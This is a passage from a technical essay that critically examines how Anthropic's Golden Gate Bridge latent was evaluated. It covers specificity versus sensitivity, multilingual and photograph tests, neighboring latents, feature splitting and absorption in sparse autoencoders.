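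The two ways of measuring specificity can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. It has 1,000 activations, with strength given as a fraction of the maximum. Most are weak and only occasionally occur on text about the bridge, while a few are strong and almost always do. Within each group in the example, activations on bridge text have the same average strength as the others.

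| | Activations | Mean strength | About the bridge | Total strength | Total strength on bridge text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 900 | 0.05 | 180 (20%) | 45 | 9 |
| Strong | 100 | 0.6 | 98 (98%) | 60 | 58.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.105 | 278 | 105 | 67.8 |

Specificity is about 28% by count (278/1,000) and about 65% by activation mass, or total activation strength (67.8/105). If all we know is that the latent is active, the text is probably not about the bridge, yet text about the bridge accounts for most of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Huben and Anthropic could therefore both be describing such a latent correctly.

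Discarding all the weak activations would make the latent a more reliable sign of the bridge, raising specificity to 98%, but it would also remove 180 of the 278 activations on bridge text.

Specificity by mass also depends heavily on the mean of the weak activations. It would be 88% if that mean were 0.01 instead of 0.05, and 51% if it were 0.1. Weighting by size assumes that an activation twice as strong counts for twice as much, which nobody has established. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses latents to test hypotheses about collections of text, cautions that activation size is not yet well understood. By default, its method records only whether a latent is active.

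For the question of what the latent represents, neither percentage is decisive, because neither measures an activation's effect on what Sonnet does next.

### What the judge and the bins can hide

Opus graded a single description without comparing it with alternatives. A passage about the bridge would also fit "landmarks of San Francisco" or "famous suspension bridges" fairly well, so a high grade shows that the label suits the passage, but not that it is the best label for the latent or that it will predict the effects of steering. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and generation and probably learned many of the same associations, so Opus might find a connection plausible for the same reason that Sonnet's activity reflects it. Templeton and colleagues checked a number of the grades by hand and found that Opus generally handled the examples correctly, but they don't report how often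 their judgments agreed with its grades.

A stricter test uses pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. In an evaluation Anthropic described in August 2024, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept. The researchers look for latents that are active on only one of the sentences, then show Claude a latent's strongest examples and ask which sentence activated it. They developed the test because latents often behaved unexpectedly on such pairs. For example, a "flower" latent might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another, which means either that the latent doesn't match a human concept or that its label isn't precise enough. To test the bridge latent, one could pair a sentence about crossing the Golden Gate Bridge with the same sentence about the Bay Bridge.

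The sample size also limits the result. If the 1,000 activations were a random draw and Huben's estimate is about right, fewer than 100 of them were strong. Even if there were 100 and all of them came from passages that mentioned the bridge, the true failure rate among strong activations could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). That is precise enough to describe the latent, but not to support claims about rare exceptions.

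The browsable text samples can also mislead because Anthropic drew them from evenly spaced bins between zero and the maximum activation. Suppose that in the invented example all 900 weak activations are below 0.1 and the 100 strong ones are spread over the rest of the range. With ten bins, the lowest would hold 90% of the activations, but a reader who looked at a few samples from each bin would see mostly text about the bridge. If the samples came from deciles, which each hold the same number of activations, nine groups would contain mostly unrelated text and one would contain text about the bridge. The maximum is also a single observation, so one unusually strong passage would stretch all the bins and push more activations into the lowest.

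Evenly spaced bins are a sensible way to see how a latent's meaning changes with activation strength, but readers also need the number of activations in each bin, which Huben asked Anthropic to add to the pages. Huben could estimate the 10% only because the paper's chart includes the distribution of activations.

### How labels hold up across the range

Later research on smaller models suggests that weak activations are usually meaningful, but differ from strong ones in more than strength. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without labels. They showed a judge five short passages, four that activated a latent to a similar degree and one that did not, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 65% over 56 latents, and 78% when the passages came from the highest activation deciles.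 Accuracy was lowest for the weakest activations but stayed well above chance. For the clearest latents, it was above 75% at every activation level.

In a second experiment, all five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different activation decile. If the latent represented something either present or absent, the judge, a language model, should do no better than chance at finding the odd one. It succeeded 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom. When most passages came from low deciles, it essentially never beat chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% for a strong passage among weak ones. This is plausibly because strong examples resemble one another, so a weak one stands out, while weak examples vary too much for a strong one to stand out. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents have more than one meaning, are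 not all-or-nothing, or both.

This fits the published description of the bridge latent, which responds to one bridge when strongly active and to a mixture of things when weakly active. However, their SAEs kept only the 32 largest activations at each token, which removes many of the small values that a ReLU SAE like Anthropic's keeps, so the bridge latent's weak activations could well be noisier than those in their SAEs.

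Common ways of scoring labels test few weak activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure used in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. A language model writes a label from ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly and five more drawn with probability proportional to their activation. The label is then scored on ten random passages and only four chosen for their activation, two from the top and two from the weighted draw. A label could score well on this test and be wrong about most of the latent's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws both labelling and test examples more evenly, from every quartile of nonzero activations. It also adds harder negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. For the bridge latent, these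 might be passages about other San Francisco landmarks.

The scores themselves can be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two language models by four methods while varying the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording. One method, purity, is similar to the bridge experiment. A judge grades passages for the presence of a concept, and the score is high if the latent's strongest activations fall on passages with that concept. The random draw alone accounted for 67% of the variance in purity for one model and 62% for the other. Average scores over many latents stayed fairly steady, which hid the changes in individual latents' scores. A new draw might therefore shift the balance of grades for the bridge latent's weak activations, but it is less likely to overturn the result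 for strong activations, where the grades were so uniform.

All of this concerns whether the bridge is present when the latent is active, but a latent can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent with the published label "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate it, because its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Testing labels on newly written text can expose such failures. *SAGE* (2025) does this in repeated rounds of proposing, testing and revising explanations, partly to catch latents that respond to several distinct patterns. Huben suggested a simpler check for the bridge latent, searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at every occurrence.

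## Responses to other languages and to photographs

Searching for every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge", as Huben suggested, would be one way to estimate the latent's sensitivity, or how often it is active when the bridge is present:

sensitivity = (passages about the bridge that activate the latent) / (all passages about the bridge)

A latent's sensitivity, which machine learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of passages about the bridge on which it activates. Sensitivity can't be inferred from specificity, because specificity is calculated only from the latent's activations and leaves out the passages it misses. Suppose that a latent has 278 activations on text about the bridge, each in a different passage. Its sensitivity is 93% if the collection contains 300 passages about the bridge and 9% if it contains 3,000, but its specificity is the same in both cases.

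Sonnet can presumably recognize the bridge in a novel, an engineering report or a Greek encyclopedia. If the latent were active only in English travel writing, Sonnet would have to represent the bridge differently everywhere else, and the latent would be at best part of how Sonnet represents the bridge.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to quantify than specificity, mainly because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. If Claude wrote a hundred passages about the bridge, most would probably give its full name and mention fog, so the latent's score would depend on the kind of passage Claude tends to write. A latent can also seem insensitive because its label is too broad. One labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" might represent something narrower, such as the bridge as a sight to visit, and therefore stay inactive on a passage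 about steel corrosion. This labeling problem gets worse as concepts get more abstract.

The bridge is an easier case than most because a simple search can find its distinctive name. But the search returns only passages that contain the name, so it can't show whether the latent responds to descriptions that don't name the bridge.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. They gave a language model 15 text samples that activate a latent, asked it to write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new samples activated the latent. They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new samples, and 23 on a fifth or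 fewer. To check whether the new samples resembled the originals, human annotators examined 62 that had failed to activate the latent. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for text that did activate the latent, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than to poor samples.

By that count, about 94% of highly interpretable latents respond to more than half of the text they should respond to, which is encouraging for the bridge latent. But average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million, and standard ReLU dictionaries, the type that contains the bridge latent, scored worst of the seven types that Tian and colleagues compared on Gemma. The bridge latent's dictionary is over thirty times larger than any they tested, and nobody has shown whether sensitivity keeps falling at that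 size. Absorption could cause such a decline, for instance if a separate latent for the bridge's construction responded to passages on that subject in place of the bridge latent.

Tian and colleagues tested only latents with at least 15 activating samples in two million tokens, so a latent for a single landmark might not have qualified. Their method would also not settle the question of the name, because the five published text examples for the bridge latent all name the bridge, and a model that imitated them would probably name it too.

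### Six sentences from Wikipedia

Templeton and colleagues ran what they call a basic check rather than a full measurement. They gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Articles in other languages often add the English name in parentheses, so they removed any English parentheticals first. The latent was strongly active on all six sentences, and on each it had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

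That ranking is more impressive than activity alone, because a latent for Greek text or for the openings of encyclopedia articles could be active at every token of a sentence, and the bridge latent still ranked higher. But an average doesn't show where in the sentence the latent was active. A very strong response to the name could give the same average as a moderate response to the whole sentence.

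The bridge's name is formed differently across the six languages. The Chinese and Russian names translate the meaning of "Golden Gate", while the Greek name is the Greek word for "bridge" followed by a phonetic spelling of the English "Golden Gate". The Japanese sentence gives both a phonetic spelling and a translation. The names share no single spelling or sound, so the latent must depend on something Sonnet's earlier layers compute from them. This is good evidence that the latent doesn't simply respond to an English phrase.

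The multilingual result is much weaker evidence against the other alternatives. All six sentences begin with the bridge's name and mention the strait, and most also mention San Francisco or California, so a latent for San Francisco landmarks could have responded to them too. Templeton and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to test comparable opening sentences about the Brooklyn Bridge and San Francisco's Bay Bridge in the same six languages.

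"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not report how often mentions of the bridge in other languages activate the latent. Even if its six example sentences were a random sample, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61% (at 95% confidence). The sample is instead about as favorable as possible, because each sentence is a formal definition of a famous subject, the six resemble translations of one another, and Wikipedia was probably in the training text. A more informative test would measure how many random mentions from newspapers, novels and forums in each language activate the latent.

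In its public announcement, Anthropic claimed more broadly that latents like this one respond to an entity's "name or description in many languages". Each Wikipedia sentence contains both a name and a description, so the check can't show that a description alone would be enough. It also can't rule out a subtler version of the name reading, in which Sonnet internally converts each foreign name into the English one and the latent responds to the result.

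### Shared latents in later models

Research on later models makes a language-independent bridge latent less surprising. In March 2025, Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same latents for smallness and oppositeness are active in all three languages. Together they activate a concept of largeness, which more language-specific parts of the model then turn into a word in the appropriate language.

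The researchers tested this account by replacing the latents for "small" in each language with latents for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in French and Chinese as well. The Brooklyn Bridge swap suggested for Sonnet could work across languages too, with a latent from an English sentence replacing the bridge latent in the Greek one. If Sonnet then wrote about New York in Greek, later layers would be using such latents in the same way in both languages, which the Wikipedia check did not test.

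Anthropic also measured how many latents a paragraph shares with its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The check on the bridge latent had no such baseline. The overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers, where Anthropic had trained the bridge latent's dictionary. It also grew with model size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of latents shared across languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

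The sharing was only partial, though. Of 27 latents in the groups that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three versions of the prompt, but only ten mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. Latents that promote words for "large" also had stronger direct effects on the English words than on the others. By analogy, the bridge latent could be active in Korean and still affect Sonnet's Korean output less than its English output.

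*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained on different proportions of English and finds that representations shared across languages form even when no language dominates. A shared bridge latent therefore need not depend on converting text into English first. Sonnet's mix of training languages is private, however, and English may well play a larger role in Sonnet than in the most balanced of these models.

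These results make it more likely that Sonnet has some language-independent representation of the bridge. They are weaker evidence that this latent is that representation, because a latent for San Francisco tourism could respond to just as many languages.

### The photograph and the Taylor Swift filter

Sonnet accepts images as well as text, but Anthropic trained the dictionary on text alone, so a photograph is a hard test of whether a latent generalizes.

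When Templeton and colleagues looked at which latents images activate, they found a set that was often strongly active whatever the image showed. These would have crowded the top of any ranking. To remove them, the researchers discarded every latent that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The latents most active on an image of the Golden Gate Bridge were then:

1. the bridge latent
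2. two latents for places and things in San Francisco, including the city's phone numbers
3. a latent for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails

The bridge latent's first-place ranking is good evidence that it responds to more than written words. It can respond to a photograph without a caption, and a latent that only matched spellings in several languages would not be expected to do so.

The bridge latent is the most active one on a photograph of the bridge, but it could still be just a strong association with what the picture shows. The photograph contains no phone numbers, yet it also activates, less strongly, latents that respond to San Francisco phone numbers in text, so Sonnet's activity does include such associations. Another latent in the dictionary, for discussions of backdoors in computer code, is active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive.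 This might reflect an abstract concept of secret access, or just a loose connection between spying and hacking.

One portrait is a fairly weak filter. It can remove latents that respond to images in general, and perhaps some for people or celebrities, but probably not those for outdoor scenes, water, large structures or the color red. A photograph of a different red suspension bridge would be a stricter filter, because any latent that remained would have to distinguish the two bridges.

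Templeton and colleagues show more images that activate the latent to different degrees, but they chose these by hand. Without a random sample, nobody can estimate how often the latent fails to activate on a photograph of the bridge or activates on a photograph of something else.

### How a picture can reach a direction learned from text

The dictionary was trained without images, but it can still respond to them because its input is Sonnet's activity. If Sonnet converts a picture of the bridge into much the same activity as a sentence about the bridge, the dictionary's encoder will compute much the same result. This does not explain why a model would represent the two so similarly.

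In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied this mapping by connecting an existing image network to an existing language model, Gemma-2-2b-it. The image network turns a picture into 256 vectors, and a single linear map (the adapter) converts these into vectors that the language model takes in alongside its text tokens. The researchers kept both networks fixed and trained only the adapter, on captions and on questions about pictures. The adapter could therefore succeed only by producing vectors that the language model's existing text processing could use.

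Venhoff and colleagues then applied SAEs trained on text to the activity at the image positions, layer by layer. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed this activity poorly, and the most active latents rarely had labels that matched the picture. Around layer 18 of 26, the reconstruction error fell, fewer latents were active, and the labels matched much more often. To exclude latents that respond to almost anything, the researchers discarded those active on more than 5% of their images or more than 0.5% of the text used for the labels, a more thorough version of the Taylor Swift filter.

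A model can map pictures onto directions it learned from text just because that helps it describe them. Sonnet's design is private, and it may work differently, for example if Anthropic trained the whole model on images. In Gemma, pictures align with text at layer 18 of 26, about 70% of the way through the model, while the bridge latent is halfway through Sonnet. Either Sonnet aligns pictures with text earlier, or some latents can respond correctly before the alignment is complete.

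Pictures and text may still go through largely separate processing. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) finds that models that handle both use different components for equivalent tasks on images and on text. Swapping in the other medium's components for handling the question or generating the answer preserved performance, but swapping the components that process the picture or passage itself made it worse. The bridge latent might therefore be a point where two separate routes meet, or a direction that both activate but only one relies on. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces connections between latents in such models and finds distinct circuits of visual latents that support associations between images and concepts. To learn which description fits the bridge latent, researchers would have to trace what it affects when Sonnet answers a question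 about a photograph.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a closer study of pictures made from text. It reported that a single latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to eyes in prose in several languages, in faces made of typed characters, and in drawings written as SVG, a code for describing shapes. The researchers removed all comments that might identify the drawing, then varied the rest. An "@" sign activated the latent only when enough of a face came before it. When they moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared.

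Some of the latents the researchers studied also responded to the wrong thing. When they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in a drawing of a dog, a latent for mouths was most active on the dog's red collar. This looks like the sort of mistake that must be possible under Harding's account of representation, although the researchers don't report whether the model went on to treat the collar as a mouth. In another drawing, no nose latent was active until they moved the code for the nose after the code for the eyes. A language model reads from start to finish, so a latent can fail to activate just because the relevant context comes later. The experiments use drawings in text, not photographs, but they show that small, deliberate changes to an input can reveal a lot about a latent.

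### A comparison with concept cells

Neuroscientists have found cells in the human brain, now known as concept cells, that respond to a person or place across pictures and words. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. In another recording, a small group of neurons responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The researchers warned that they could try only a tiny fraction of possible stimuli, about a hundred pictures in a typical screening session. A neuron that had seemed to respond only to the actor Jennifer Aniston responded the next day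 to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The bridge latent's image ranking calls for even more caution, because it rests on one picture of the bridge and one of Taylor Swift.

### A contrast set for the bridge

Templeton and colleagues report no series of contrasting tests for the bridge latent, but they did run one on a different latent. That latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages. It was inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it does not represent typos in general. It was also active on division by zero, so it does not represent only typos in code. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors.

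A series of test inputs for the bridge would need to separate it from its name, appearance and city. This is hard because a model that recognizes the bridge can infer all three. A description that omits the name might still activate a latent for the name if Sonnet can infer it. The most useful inputs are therefore those that share one of these properties with the bridge but describe something else. An unusually good example in Chinese is the Kinmen Bridge, which has linked two islands in Taiwan's Kinmen County since 2022 and has exactly the same Chinese name as the Golden Gate Bridge, 金門大橋.

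The table shows how active the latent should be under each interpretation, assuming Sonnet correctly identifies what each input is about. "Weak" includes no activity.

| Input | The bridge | Its name | Its look | Its city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about Joseph Strauss's 1937 bridge, without its name, color or location | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Black-and-white photograph of the bridge half built | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
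| Sentence about a racehorse called Golden Gate Bridge | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Chinese sentence about the Kinmen Bridge | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Photograph of Lisbon's red suspension bridge | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Photograph of a San Francisco cable car | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Each reading predicts a different column, although no single row would show which reading is correct. The racehorse sentence might somewhat activate the latent even if the latent represents the bridge, because the horse's name alludes to the bridge. The Kinmen sentence is a clearer test because the name Kinmen has nothing to do with California.

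Researchers should test dozens of versions of the input in each row, drawn at random where possible, so that one odd photograph can't determine the result. For text, they should record both the peak activation and the activation at the end of the passage, since the decisive clue may come last. They should also ask Sonnet what each input shows, because strong activation on a look-alike is evidence against the bridge interpretation only if Sonnet has identified the look-alike correctly.

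The latent might also respond to a mixture of these properties, as a direction only associated with the Golden Gate Bridge easily could. Pictures of the Bay Bridge would help test this, because that bridge is in San Francisco and its western half is a suspension bridge. If each shared property adds to the activation, these pictures should activate the latent more than pictures of cable cars or of gray suspension bridges elsewhere. If the latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge, they should activate it strongly only when Sonnet mistakes the Bay Bridge for the Golden Gate Bridge.

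## The nearest latents and how they share the bridge's content

The dictionary also has latents for the Golden Gate Bridge's surroundings, so if the bridge latent does mix the bridge with them, comparing it with other latents should reveal this. Templeton and colleagues looked for the latents whose decoder directions are closest to the bridge latent's. They also listed the latents most active alongside it on the word "Bridge". Unlike the bridge latent's responses to text and photographs, the distances between decoder directions are evidence about its decoder direction.

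### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the bridge latent had the decoder direction (1, 0) and the San Francisco latent had (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

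Because of this overlap, steering along one direction also moves the residual stream along its neighbors' directions. For example, adding 10 × (1, 0) moves it 10 units along the bridge direction and 10 × 0.6 = 6 units along the San Francisco direction. Steering with the neighbors is therefore an important control for claims about steering with the bridge latent.

Those 6 units matter only if later layers respond to them. A layer that reads along (0.6, 0.8) would register 6, while one that reads along (0, 1.25), the San Francisco latent's corrected encoder direction in that example, would register 0. Nobody knows which of these Sonnet's later layers resemble more, so the cosine similarity measures how far steering moves the vector toward a neighbor, but not how much that changes Sonnet's behavior.

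How to interpret a given cosine similarity also depends on the number of dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. Among 12 million random directions, roughly the number of live latents in the largest dictionary, the one nearest to the bridge latent would reach about 0.05 by chance. A neighbor at 0.3 would be very unlikely to be an accident, but some latent has to be the nearest even if none are related. Templeton and colleagues describe the order of the neighbors but do not give their cosine similarities, so the case that the neighborhood is meaningful depends on how well the neighbors' subjects fit together.

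### From Alcatraz to the Isle of Skye

The latents closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a former military base at the southern end of the bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near San Francisco, are farther away. Latents for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are farther still. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the distance between latents' decoder directions roughly matches how related their concepts are.

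*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents such neighborhoods as two-dimensional maps, and comes with an interactive map made with a method called UMAP. A flat map can't preserve all the distances. At most three points on a sheet of paper can be equally far from one another, whereas a space with thousands of dimensions has room for thousands. If eleven San Francisco latents were all equally similar to one another, the map would still have to put some pairs closer together than others, and a reader might see subgroups that don't exist. UMAP is designed mainly to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors, so the gaps between clusters and the apparent spread of each cluster are much less reliable. A map is therefore a good way to find candidate neighbors, but a claim that Skye is farther away than Yosemite should rest on the cosine similarities.

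Work by Bolik and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that the match with human ideas of relatedness is close. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between the sets of latents each activates, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a small open model. They compared these overlaps with human ratings of how typical things are of a category, such as a robin or a penguin as a bird. For most categories, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated. The overlaps more closely tracked the model's own measure of similarity. This doesn't directly contradict the finding about the bridge, which is based on the angles between decoder directions rather than on which latents are active. But Bolik and colleagues made the comparison systematically, while the judgment that the bridge's neighbors are related comes from reading their labels.

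### What nearness can prove

The obvious reason the Alcatraz latent is near the bridge latent is that people write about both places in the same texts, such as guidebooks. When Sonnet processes either name, its residual stream probably contains much of the same information about San Francisco, and both decoder directions could include some of it. The two latents would then be close whether the bridge latent represented the bridge itself or only San Francisco sightseeing.

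The same neighborhood contains a group of latents about earthquakes. These show the role of shared context more clearly, because earthquakes aren't landmarks or places but often come up in texts about San Francisco.

The Isle of Skye is more interesting because few texts about the bridge mention it. Both are places people travel to see, which suggests that the bridge latent's decoder direction includes information about what kind of thing the bridge is, as well as where it is. A representation of the bridge would plausibly include this information, but so would a direction for "famous sights, especially in San Francisco". Skye could also be near because travel writing has a recognizable style, in which case the common factor would be the genre of the texts rather than the kind of place.

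A shared word might also be enough to make two latents neighbors. Near a latent for immunology, Templeton and colleagues found a separate cluster about immunity in legal and social contexts. The two kinds of immunity share the abstract idea of protection from something, but they also share a name. Templeton and colleagues describe neighbors in general as sharing "a related meaning or context", which fits all of these explanations.

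None of the bridge latent's neighbors named in the paper is another bridge. The neighbors it describes concern places and tourism and have little to do with engineering, but this may only reflect which examples Templeton and colleagues chose to mention. It would be more informative to compare the latent with one for the Brooklyn Bridge, which is the same kind of structure in a different city, and one for an ordinary San Francisco office building. If nearness mostly followed how often two things appear in the same texts, the decoder direction would look like an association. If other suspension bridges were closer than their appearances in the same texts would predict, the direction would contain information about the bridge as a bridge, though this would not show that Sonnet uses the information.

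### The five latents most active on "Bridge"

Neighbors in the dictionary need not be active at the same time. To see which latents represent the bridge together, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and ranked the latents by their activation on "Bridge":

1. the bridge latent
2. a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. a latent for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
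4. a latent for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, also across languages, as in the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
5. a latent for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

One could argue that the whole set of latents represents the concept together. The other four would nearly identify the bridge without the bridge latent, because a famous landmark whose name contains "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" can hardly be anything else. Two broader latents could identify New York City in a similar way. Templeton and colleagues also found that steering usually requires values beyond a latent's observed range. They suspect this is because they change only one latent, when several related ones would normally be active together. If so, the bridge latent usually supplies only part of the information about the bridge that Sonnet's later layers receive.

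The bridge latent was the most active latent in both lists, but the latents after it changed. On the photograph of the bridge, the next most active latents were for San Francisco, landmarks and nature trails, none of which is among the five above. The latents for the word "bridge" and the phrase "Golden Gate" are useful for reading a name, which the photograph doesn't contain. The bridge latent is therefore the dictionary's best candidate for a latent that represents the bridge regardless of how it is presented. But two lists are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues used prompts like these to find latents, so it is not surprising that the one they selected ranks first in both.

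The list also covers only a small part of Sonnet's activity. The five latents at the top of the ranking have clear labels, but the other active latents may be much harder to interpret. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) examined the active latents in publicly available dictionaries for two open models and found that, on average, 75% had labels with no clear relation to the text, though some of those labels may be bad.

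### Sets that change when an adjective is added

Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun turns off some of the latents that were active on it. They put each of 200 nouns into a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five compatible adjectives and recorded which latents stayed active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents were no longer active, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The trend was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This is not what we would expect if a set of latents represented the Golden Gate Bridge as a simple list of properties. Describing the bridge as foggy should then add latents without removing any, because it is still the same bridge.

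This instability seems avoidable. On artificial data built from known directions, sufficiently wide dictionaries represented two combined features with nearly the expected union of the latents for each one. Apparently, either real language models combine features less neatly, or the dictionaries describe them less faithfully.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where they disappeared, most of these had an input close to zero on the noun, which suggests that they had faded rather than been suppressed. Bolik and colleagues also found that missing latents had slightly less accurate labels on average than those that stayed. This is weak evidence that a clearly labeled latent like the bridge latent would be among the more stable ones.

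Anyone with access to the dictionary could easily test the bridge latent in this way. If it stayed active in "the foggy old red Golden Gate Bridge" while its four companion latents switched on and off, the case for the single latent would be stronger. If it often switched off too, neither the latent nor the set would be a stable unit.

### One San Francisco latent, then two, then eleven

The number of latents that share a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The latents in the larger dictionaries stay close to the original in direction and meaning, but each covers a narrower part of the concept.

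All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the difference in the number of San Francisco latents can't come from Sonnet. That number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Excluding dead latents, the dictionaries have about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million latents, a ratio of roughly 1 : 3 : 11, and the San Francisco latents increase as 1 : 2 : 11. With only one example this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if San Francisco received a fixed share of a dictionary of any size.

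Larger dictionaries also add latents for new concepts. The middle and largest dictionaries have earthquake latents near the bridge, but the smallest has none in that neighborhood. To study when a concept gets its own latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The frequency a concept needed to get its own latent was similar across the categories. When they multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

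The threshold is roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one, and once in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this pattern is connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is roughly 1/n as frequent as the most common. If a dictionary's N live latents represented the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, which fits the pattern.

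Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge came up once in 2 million tokens. It would then probably have its own latent in the middle and largest dictionaries but not in the smallest, where some combination of latents for San Francisco, landmarks and bridges would have to represent it. (The smallest does have the latent for tourist attractions that responds to the bridge.) Someone with only the smallest dictionary might conclude that Sonnet represents the bridge through several general concepts, while someone with the largest might conclude that it has one representation for the bridge. In a dictionary ten times larger than that, the bridge latent might itself split, for example into latents for the bridge as a sight, as a road and as a feat of engineering. So the existence of exactly one bridge latent is weak evidence of how many parts Sonnet's own representation has.

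### Why training favors specific latents

The sparsity penalty helps explain why general latents give way to specific ones. Suppose that Sonnet represents the bridge by adding two perpendicular vectors, one for San Francisco and one for whatever sets the bridge apart from the rest of the city. On a token about the bridge, the residual stream contains 10 units of each:

x = 10 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0, 1) = (10, 10)

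A dictionary with one latent for each part would reconstruct this perfectly with two activations of 10, for a total of 20. A single latent with the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) would reconstruct it just as well with an activation of about 14.1. Ignoring shrinkage, the single latent lowers the penalty by 29% every time the bridge comes up. The total reduction grows with how often people mention the bridge, so it makes sense that frequent combinations get their own latents first.

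The single latent saves this much only if the San Francisco latent stays inactive on tokens about the bridge. This inactivity is called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one of their examples, a latent for words that start with S is not active on "short", because a latent for that word already carries the information that it starts with S. A researcher who looked only at the general latent would see that it misses "short" but not why.

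The bridge latent might have absorbed San Francisco in the same way. In the calculation, its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the San Francisco latent's, although the two parts are separate in Sonnet. The similarity would then come from the dictionary using fewer active latents. Steering with the bridge latent would also push Sonnet toward San Francisco as much as toward anything specific to the bridge, even if the latent were active only on the bridge.

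The published lists are ambiguous about whether absorption happened. If it did, we would expect no general San Francisco latent among the five most active on the word "Bridge". There is none, though one could have been sixth. But on the photograph, two San Francisco latents were the most active after the bridge latent, so any absorption is at most partial.

Absorption alone doesn't explain the unstable sets that Bolik and colleagues found. Their results were broadly the same for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, as for other SAEs. The researchers also think interference between overlapping directions is unlikely to account for the size of the losses.

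### Whether there are natural units to find

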